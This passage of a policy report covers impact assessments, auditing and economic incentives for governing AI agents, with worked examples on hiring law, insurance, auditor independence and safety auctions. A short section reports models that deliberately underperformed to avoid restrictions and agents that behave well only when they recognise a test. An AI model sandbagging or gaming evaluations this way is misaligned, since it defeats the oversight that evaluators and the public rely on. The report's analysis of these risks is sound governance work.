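Gemini looks much better than Claude in the first row and much worse in the second, so neither result depends on the model alone. Buyers got 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices and 14.3% when buyers did. Bargaining in pairs came closest to competitive prices, so a designer who measured only prices would have chosen it, even though it was the least productive arrangement and missed almost half the possible gains.

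A simulation meant to test a fee or a penalty should therefore copy the live market's matching, information and order of moves as closely as possible. Chupilkin tested only one small set of values and costs, so the percentages themselves may not hold in other markets.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that can tell a test from the real market might obey a rule only during the test. This is a practical concern, since Bergemann and colleagues cite models that deliberately underperformed after learning that a high score would bring restrictions. Repeating the test reduces the effect of chance, but an agent that recognises the test once will probably recognise it every time.

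Project Deal suggests a partial remedy, which is to run test copies beside the real market, with the same listings and instructions, so that agents have few clues about which one is real. This suits tests of prices and ordinary bargaining, but an operator cannot safely release hostile agents into a live market or let a real bank fail. For those tests, the operator could compare some harmless behaviour, such as how often agents keep small promises, in the simulation and in live trade. A large difference would be reason to distrust the simulation's other results.

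## Carrying out an impact assessment that can change a decision

An impact assessment uses predictions of agents' behavior from simulations and trials to estimate what will happen to people, so that a system can be stopped or changed before it harms anyone. It needs a threshold for acceptable harm, such as a maximum number of wrongly refused payments, and a consequence for crossing it, such as a ban or a duty to add human review. Otherwise, the owner can record a terrible result and deploy anyway. After deployment, somebody has to measure the real effects and reopen the decision if they are worse than the estimate. If nobody does this, the owner gains by making optimistic estimates.

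### From drawing the boundary to reopening the decision

Suppose a government department receives 50,000 applications a year for hardship payments and wants an agent to decide them. The figures are invented.

The assessors start by setting the system's boundary, which determines what to include in the assessment. The department's agent relies on a contractor's agent to confirm identities, and many applicants use their own agents to fill in the form. If the boundary contains only the department's agent, a refusal caused by a faulty identity check will look correct, because the applicant will appear to have given no valid proof. The boundary should therefore include everything that can change the outcome, as well as the staff who handle appeals.

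The assessors next list the people the system affects. These include applicants, their children, landlords waiting for rent, and people who give up on the form and never apply. The department has no record of that last group, so the assessors have to ask advice centres and others outside the department about them.

The assessors then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. Suppose tests suggest that the agent would wrongly refuse 2% of applications, or 1,000 a year, and that 5% of those refusals, or 50 a year, would lead to an eviction. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a leak that exposes all 50,000 applicants' records, which also averages 50 people a year. But the evictions would happen every year, while the leak will probably never happen and would affect everyone at once if it did. Reporting only the averages would hide this difference. A late payment doesn't give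 an evicted family its home back, so the assessors should also record whether each harm can be undone.

If a person reviewed every refusal and caught 70% of the wrongful ones, evictions would fall from 50 to 15. With a limit of 20 evictions, the department could deploy the agent only with this review. It should set the limit before it sees the estimates, or it may be tempted to pick one that its agent already meets. Publishing the assessment lets applicants and their advocates challenge the figures.

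With the review in place, the department expects 300 wrongful refusals a year, or 0.6% of applications. Each month it could have independent staff recheck 500 random applications, and it could reopen the assessment if they find 8 or more wrongful refusals. If the estimate is right, they will find 3 on average, and will find 8 or more by chance in about 1% of months. If the true rate is four times the estimate, they will find 8 or more in about 91% of months. The department should also repeat the whole assessment on a schedule, and whenever it changes the agent's model or tools.

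The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* set out a similar sequence for public authorities. Screening determines which systems need an assessment, with one list of systems that always do and another of systems that don't. The rules also provide for an expert audit, publication, repeat assessments and a way to complain.

### Scoring a system with Canada's questionnaire

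The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete and publish an impact assessment before an automated decision system goes into production. Departments use the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that produces a score. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Departments fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before production, to check that the answers match what they built.

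The last column shows invented scores for the hardship agent.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Hardship agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Project** (such as the reasons for automation) | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| **System** (such as who developed it) | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| **Algorithm** (such as whether it can explain its outputs) | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| **Decision** (what kind of decision it makes) | 1 | 8 | 2 |
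| **Impact** (such as effects on rights, health and income) | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| **Data** (such as use of personal information) | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| **Total** | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The agent's 90 points are 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III (high impact). Scores up to 25% count as Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50% as Level II (moderate), 51 to 75% as Level III and anything higher as Level IV (very high). Higher levels bring stricter duties, for instance on peer review and human involvement in decisions. Other duties apply at every level, including getting legal advice before development, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge decisions.

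Mitigation can lower the level, because a department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. With 61 points (79%), the hardship agent gets no deduction and stays at Level III. One more point, for a total of 62 (81%), reduces its score to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and moves it to Level II. A department just below the threshold therefore has a strong incentive to find one more easy point.

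The deduction is the same whichever risks the measures address, so points for privacy safeguards can offset a risk of eviction. Consultation accounts for 10 of the 77 points, so a department that scores nothing for it could still earn the other 67 (87%) and get the full deduction.

A department can also benefit from not knowing an answer, because the instructions are then to select the option with the lowest score. If this department couldn't answer data questions worth 6 of its 90 points, its score would fall to 84, just under 50%, and the agent would be at Level II. It would be safer to assign the highest score until the department finds out the answer.

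The level determines the duties. One set of published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* from the Government of Canada, which used an older version of the tool, required a plain-language explanation of the main factors behind each decision, but no staff training and no approval before the system could operate.

Departments must review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. But the score is not a forecast, so later results cannot prove it wrong. For later results to test the assessment, the department would need to publish the rate of wrongful refusals it expects next to the score, and say what rate would make it reconsider.

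### The European and international methods

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights. According to the Spanish consumer federation CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), the duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or insurance risk assessment. It does not cover an ordinary private employer whose agent screens job applicants, even though the Act treats hiring systems as high-risk.

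Article 27 requires the organisation to describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to those people, the human oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs. The organisation then notifies a regulator of the results. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the organisation must stop, and it doesn't require the regulator's approval. CECU describes the exercise as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements.

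The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring. Systems already in use by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment also lets organisations reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments, and instructs the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire to simplify compliance. These changes will save work, but a questionnaire can also make it easier to give standard answers.

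The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a voluntary method called HUDERIA in November 2024. Assessors first analyse the context to find which risks deserve more work. They consult the people the system would affect, then rate each possible harm by how likely and serious it would be, how many people it would reach and whether anyone could reverse it. They then draw up a mitigation plan and revisit the assessment as circumstances change. HUDERIA gives affected people a larger role than the Canadian score does, where consultation is one of several sources of points.

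ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard, gives any organisation that develops or uses AI guidance on when to carry out an impact assessment, what to document, and how to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It advises organisations to set their own thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. A company can therefore follow the guidance and still choose a threshold that its product will never cross.

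| | Threshold | Consequence of crossing it | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada's tool** | four bands of scores | stricter duties | scheduled reviews, and a review after changes |
| **Article 27** | none for the result | none set by the article | an update when the facts change |
| **HUDERIA** | assessors' ratings of each harm | a mitigation plan | repeated reviews |
| **ISO/IEC 42005** | the organisation's own | the organisation's own | monitoring and review |

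Canada's tool comes closest to a control because a higher score automatically brings further duties. The other methods can work just as well if the organisation, or a law that refers to them, ties duties to their results.

### Harm that no single deployer sees

All four methods start from one system and the organisation responsible for it. With many agents, every organisation's assessment can be accurate and still miss the main harm.

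Suppose ten employers each use an agent that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the agents make independent mistakes, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten agents run on the same model and make identical mistakes, the chance is 20%. Each employer would find the same 20% error rate in its own assessment in both cases.

Small effects can also add up. Say the fish stock in a lake grows by 50 tonnes a month and 40 agents each take 2 tonnes a month. Each agent's owner can truthfully report that the agent takes only 4% of the growth, but together the agents take 160% of it.

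To catch such harms, someone who can see all the agents has to assess them together and apply a threshold to the total. A marketplace could do this for its own members. It might require a new assessment whenever the number of agents doubles, or when more than 30% of them run on one model. The first trigger would have helped in the simulations of Willis and colleagues, where groups of 64 had far lower welfare than groups of four. In an open network, though, there may be nobody with both the data and the authority to do this. Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each risk they examine, and find that some are not the responsibility of any existing organisation.

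The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (September 2026) presents proposals that came out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. The memo's subject is principles and thresholds for governing multi-agent AI, and it recommends action in five areas:

- **Identify:** standard agent IDs and registers of models
- **Evaluate:** tests of how agents behave with other systems, including collusion and conflict
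- **Monitor:** continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works as fast as the agents do
- **Report:** a way to report incidents before they spread
- **Incentivise:** tools such as liability, insurance and purchasing standards

The first four would supply much of what an assessment of a population lacks. In the hiring example, a register of models would show that all ten employers depend on the same one. Joint tests could then measure how often the agents reject the same people, and incident reports could show whether this happens in practice. Automatic containment is the hardest to apply to hiring, because a pattern of unfair rejections may take months to become visible, whereas a program can halt a runaway trading agent within seconds.

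### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

The Canadian questionnaire covers what kind of decision a system makes, and Article 27 requires the organisation to describe how it will use the system. These questions may have no settled answer for a general-purpose agent. Reid and colleagues define an agent by a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result and tries again, so it can do a task in a way its owner never considered. An assistant deployed to book travel might cancel a meeting, hire a driver or apply for a visa.

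One response is to assess what the agent can do instead of what its owner expects it to do. If an agent can spend at most $500, can contact only approved suppliers and cannot open medical records, the assessors can estimate the worst outcome without listing every task. Locking down an agent's scope like this is one of the two settings Reid and colleagues consider for open environments. The restrictions make the agent less useful, because most of a general-purpose agent's value comes from tasks nobody foresaw.

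The owner could instead have a person approve the agent's plan for each task. Reid and colleagues note that the software around a model can include checkpoints where the agent must wait for approval. But if agents produce 10,000 plans a day and each takes three minutes to review, the owner needs about 63 full-time reviewers. If only the riskiest 2% need approval, reviewing them takes 10 hours a day, but the owner then needs a reliable way to identify those plans. An agent may also abandon an approved plan when its first attempt fails, so large changes to a plan should require approval too.

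Another approach is to start with narrow permissions and widen them as the agent builds up a record. After 300 tasks with no serious failure, the owner can be about 95% confident that the rate of serious failure is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tasks without a serious failure. A good record can therefore justify wider permissions for everyday tasks fairly quickly, but building one takes too long where a single failure would be catastrophic.

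This calculation assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. A clean record on $50 purchases is weak evidence about how an agent will handle $50,000 purchases. The count should also restart when the owner installs a new model. Approval and experience work best together, with a person checking each new kind of plan until the agent has a record on it.

### New York City's hiring law

The best evidence on whether organisations carry out such assessments comes from New York City. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year.

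*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains the main measure with an example. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% / 50% = 0.8. US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discriminatory effect, though this is only a rule of thumb. The New York law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scored 0.3 would comply with this law by publishing that result, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

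Missing data can make the ratio misleading. Suppose another 40 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool selected none of them. If all 40 were women, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 140, or 29%, and the ratio would be 0.57. Gerchick and colleagues found that tools' ratios could often be below 0.8 once they accounted for people whose data were missing.

Wright and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, although an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Employers without a visible audit may not have broken the law, because it doesn't cover every tool. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool counts only if the employer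 relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer can therefore decide that its own tool is exempt. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

That freedom may also distort the published results. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' earlier collection of 13 reports were above 0.8. The tools may have been mostly fair by this measure, or employers with poor results may have been more likely to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

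Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city agency responsible for the law. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

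Those 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Employers that had published nothing were not in the sample, so publishing an audit made official scrutiny more likely. The agency fully accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because most complaints may never have reached the agency. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained money and staff and become more aggressive in general.

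Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even without enforcement. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the people who replaced the software may have been more or less biased than it was.

### Whether assessments become paperwork

Critics object that organisations will fill in the forms and carry on as before. Under the New York law, for example, an employer can meet every requirement without making its tool any fairer. Scores can make the problem worse by seeming more precise than they are. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, warns that scores from tools such as Canada's can create new risks when they are wrong or misread, and that the tools may not do what people want.

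Self-reporting is a large part of the problem. The organisation that wants to deploy an agent usually also describes it, estimates the harm and decides whether the result is acceptable. Governments also use self-reporting. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes how New York City relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use.

In *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed strengthening Canada's checks by having a senior official sign a report confirming compliance before a system goes live. A signature makes one person answerable, but that person still works for the department that wants the system. An independent recheck of decisions, like the monthly sample for the hardship agent, would provide evidence that the department doesn't control.

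The New York studies measured whether employers and the city followed the law, not whether discrimination fell. A government could test the effect on people by requiring assessments in randomly chosen departments a year earlier than in others, then having the same outside team recheck decisions in both groups. If both groups had the same rate of wrongful refusals, the assessments probably weren't helping.

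It would be easier to count how many assessments led a department to change or abandon a system. If every assessment in a public register ended in approval with no changes, that would support the critics. It wouldn't prove them right, though, because departments may drop their worst proposals before filing anything. A register should therefore include both the assessment from the start of the design phase and the final one, so that outsiders can see what changed.

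## Giving companies a reason to comply

An employer in New York could publish a poor bias audit, or none at all, and usually face no consequences. Companies that develop and deploy agents respond to incentives as much as the agents do, so a regulator can treat the companies as the players in a game and choose the penalties and rewards they face. Which penalties and rewards will work depends largely on what the regulator can find out.

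### What each instrument requires someone to know

| | What it does | What someone must know |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine** | punishes a broken rule | whether the company broke it, and roughly what it gained |
| **Liability** | makes the company compensate victims | who caused the harm, and how large it was |
| **Compulsory insurance** | makes the company buy cover before it deploys | how much cover to require, and (for the insurer) how risky the company is |
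| **Licence** | forbids deployment without approval | whether the system is safe enough, before anyone uses it |
| **Tax** | charges for each unit of a harmful activity | how much of the activity there is, and the harm per unit |

A government can set a tax equal to the harm that each extra use does to others, like the charge on the shared server. It doesn't need to know which companies can cut back cheaply, because each company will cut back if that costs less than the tax and pay the tax otherwise. This works well for frequent, measurable harms. But nobody knows how much an extra hour of computing adds to the risk of a catastrophe, and a flat tax on computing would charge careful and careless developers the same.

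A licence works even against a company that could never pay for the damage its system might cause, because it applies before any damage is done. But the regulator has to judge the system when there is least evidence about it. If the regulator is too strict, the public loses a useful product and may never notice.

### How much the EU's fine deters

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. By the deterrence condition for graduated penalties, a 10% chance of that fine deters violations worth up to €60 million to the company, if the Commission never fines a company that complied. If skipping a safety measure saved the company €150 million, the chance of the maximum fine would have to be at least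 25% to deter it.

These figures assume the maximum fine. If the Commission typically imposed a tenth of that, a 10% chance of being fined would deter gains of only €6 million. The maximum is proportionally larger for small providers, because €15 million is more than 3% of turnover for any company with an annual turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €30 million could be fined half a year's revenue, which it may be unable to pay.

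### When the damage exceeds what a company owns

Liability has the same weakness on a larger scale. Suppose a company with €1 billion in assets risks an accident that would cause €5 billion of damage. A safety measure that costs €20 million would cut the yearly probability of the accident from 2% to 1%. The table shows expected yearly losses in millions of euros, excluding the cost of the measure.

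| | Without the measure | With the measure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone together** | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| **Company, uninsured** | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| **Company, fully insured at a price that matches its risk** | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The measure is worth taking, since it costs €20 million and saves €50 million. But the uninsured company can lose no more than it owns, so the measure would save it only €10 million, and the company skips it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance for the full €5 billion makes the company pay for the risk of damage now, through its premium, and the measure becomes profitable.

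A lower premium can reward a company for taking a measure only if the insurer can tell whether the company took it. Otherwise, the insurer charges the same premium either way, so the company saves nothing by taking the measure and has less incentive to do so than it would without insurance. Insurers can address this by inspecting their clients or leaving them to bear part of each loss.

Insurance against rare accidents is also hard to price because there are few past claims. If 50 insured companies run the same faulty model, the insurer could face 50 claims of €5 billion at once and go bankrupt itself. A government could promise to cover the largest losses, but then the public would bear the risk again.

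### Who pays the auditor

Fines, licences and premiums all rely on a report of what the company is doing. The company often chooses and pays the person who writes it, and an auditor known for finding faults may lose clients.

The best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must file a yearly audit from an auditor they hire. As safeguards, the state certified auditors every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off any that filed false reports. Yet plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, when a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

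Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and chose 233 at random for a new one with four changes:

- **Assignment:** the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
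- **Payment:** a central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- **Rechecks:** engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

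| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit** | 73% | 39% |
| **Independent particle readings in the same range** | 19% | 14% |
| **Excess of passes in audits over independent checks, all pollutants** | 29 points | 5 points |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new system. Better auditors therefore do not explain the improvement.

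The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly in water and at the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings, and drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap them. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. This pattern makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had punished about 10% of the plants by cutting off their utilities. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less under a regulator that ignored the results.

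The trial tested the four changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own, but no comparison group had the other three changes without accuracy pay. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the findings may not apply to other sectors. Pollution is unusually easy to recheck because a second team can sample the same chimney. A second team could also rerun an AI auditor's tests of a model, but an opinion that a company's internal controls are adequate is much harder to verify.

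### The American commitments of 2026

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. It keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord set no dates. In December the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

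| Due by the end of | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| **December 2026** | a safety-monitoring team of its own |
| **December 2026** | an auditor from outside the company |
| **December 2026** | a public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| **January 2027** | minimum in-house standards for those controls |
| **January 2027** | a compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) |

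The commitments were still voluntary as of 6 December, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet its own deadline by signing a contract. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering making the accord legally binding.

Each company is to hire its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. None of the five commitments calls for an outsider to assign the auditor, pay it from a common fund, recheck its work or reward its accuracy.

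People in the audit business have noticed the gap. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that proper rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The low prices in Gujarat suggest that this had happened there. Desai (2026), in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, asks who will audit the auditors. Both authors work for firms that sell such audits and might gain from stricter rules, but the trial in Gujarat independently supports their argument.

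The companies could copy the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. They could pay into a shared fund, let an outside body assign the auditors, and have a second team rerun a random fifth of the tests. The body assigning the auditors would also have to be independent. The obvious public candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the US Commerce Department. But PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

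### Private regulators that compete for clients

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, would go further and turn auditors into regulators. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry bodies that have the skill don't answer to voters. Under their proposal, which they updated in 2026, the government decides what outcome it wants and private regulators work out how to achieve it. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate.

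Their most detailed example concerns the risk that someone uses an advanced model to make biological weapons:

1. The government announces a date by which developers must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, one that attacks a model on purpose to find its weaknesses.
2. A public expert group licenses companies whose testing justifies high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make such weapons.
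3. Each developer chooses a licensed company, pays it, and can later switch to another.
4. The expert group keeps evaluating the licensed companies, and can suspend or revoke a licence.

Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because each must achieve the outcome the government sets to keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of profit to attract investors and engineers who would never work for a government agency. One regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a company that sells facial recognition could enter all of those markets under a single regulator, even if each country set its own targets.

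The main objection is that companies will prefer lenient regulators. Under Gujarat's old system, certified auditors competed by charging low fees and being lenient, even though they could lose their certificates. Hadfield and Clark recognise this risk and reply that governments must measure the results themselves and be ready to withdraw regulators' licences. They add that overseeing five or ten regulators is easier than overseeing 1,000 companies, and that regulators have reason to expose rivals who cheat.

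Suppose leniency would win a private regulator extra clients worth €6 million a year, and losing its licence would cost it €150 million in future profits. A 4% yearly chance of losing the licence would then be enough to keep it strict. But if there are only two private regulators, the government may be afraid to close one because the other would have a monopoly. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition would be hard to sustain where only two or three companies develop a type of AI, which is a serious limitation for the most advanced models.

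Governments may also fail to oversee private regulators. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which faced neither liability for their errors nor formal oversight, and the underfunded US oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. In *Both eyes open* (2023), a game-theory model of regulatory markets, the safety benefit likewise depends on rewarding private regulators for vigilance. Conflicts of interest are another difficulty, because many of the people qualified to regulate AI companies have worked for them and may own their shares. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making them sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off regulators' boards and limiting the proportion of staff from the industry.

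The proposal seems better suited to frequent accidents than to rare disasters. A government can compare the crash rates of self-driving cars under different regulators, but biological attacks are too rare for such a comparison. In the red-teaming example, the expert group would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods, which would require much of the technical skill that the scheme was meant to supply.

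Under the American commitments, companies will buy a service from private firms, as they would in a regulatory market, but there is no licence to determine who may sell it. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the September accord names no auditors. Hadfield and Clark note that the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan had already recommended support for an "AI evaluations ecosystem", though it did not oblige developers to use it.

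### Auctions that reward companies for exceeding the standard

A licence gives a company no reason to do better than the minimum. If a model needs €20 million of safety work to pass, spending €21 million brings no further benefit. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a contest. The regulator bans models that fall below the standard, pairs the rest at random, and gives a premium to the safer model in each pair. The premium could be a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers can't recover what they spent on safety.

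Let *p* be the cost of meeting the standard, *v* what the premium is worth to a company, and *F*(*v*) the chance that a random rival values it less. In equilibrium the company spends

*b* = *p* + *v* · *F*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *F*(*z*) d*z*

Suppose *p* is €20 million, every company finds it worthwhile to deploy, and the premium's value is spread evenly between zero and €10 million. The formula then reduces to 20 + *v*²/20, with amounts here and below in millions of euros.

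| Value of the premium | Spending on safety | Chance of winning | Expected gain from the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 20.20 | 20% | 0.20 |
| **5** | 21.25 | 50% | 1.25 |
| **8** | 23.20 | 80% | 3.20 |
| **10** | 25.00 | 100% | 5.00 |

A company that values the premium at 8 could spend 25 and be sure of winning, but it would gain only 8 − 5 = 3. If it spent 21.25, it would win half the time and gain 4 − 1.25 = 2.75 on average. Both are less than the 3.20 it gains by following the formula, so it keeps to the formula, and every company that wants the premium exceeds the standard.

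Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raised spending on safety by about 20% and participation by about 15%, compared with a standard alone. These figures come from calculations with assumed values, and no real companies took part. The theory also assumes that safer models cost more to build. To support this assumption, the researchers trained image classifiers on faces and raised the minority group's share of the data from 5% to 50%. The gap in error rates between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4, so collecting more data from the minority group improved fairness, at least on this measure.

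Higher participation is a doubtful benefit. The law in the model already bars systems that developers haven't submitted, so more participants means more systems on the market. Suppose deployment is worth 19 to a company that values the premium at 8. With only a standard, the company would lose 1 by entering, so it would stay out. The contest adds 3.20, so the company enters with a net gain of 2.20, and the public pays for a product that was worth less to the company than its safety costs.

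Random pairing can also be unfair, because the second-safest model loses if it meets the safest, while a mediocre model may win against a worse one. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw many times, or sharing the premium by rank so that the median company gets half. Neither remedy prevents collusion. A few developers who expect to meet in every auction could all spend the minimum, and punish anyone who spends more by competing hard in the next round.

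The largest difficulty is measuring safety. The auction needs a single score that the regulator can calculate accurately. A company may find it cheaper to train its model for the test than to make it safer, and a reward for exceeding the standard increases that temptation by making every extra point more valuable. Bornstein and colleagues leave the evaluation procedure to future work. They suggest that companies give the regulator access to their models, with audits and the threat of legal action to keep them truthful. The auction would therefore also need auditors who gain nothing from a favourable report.
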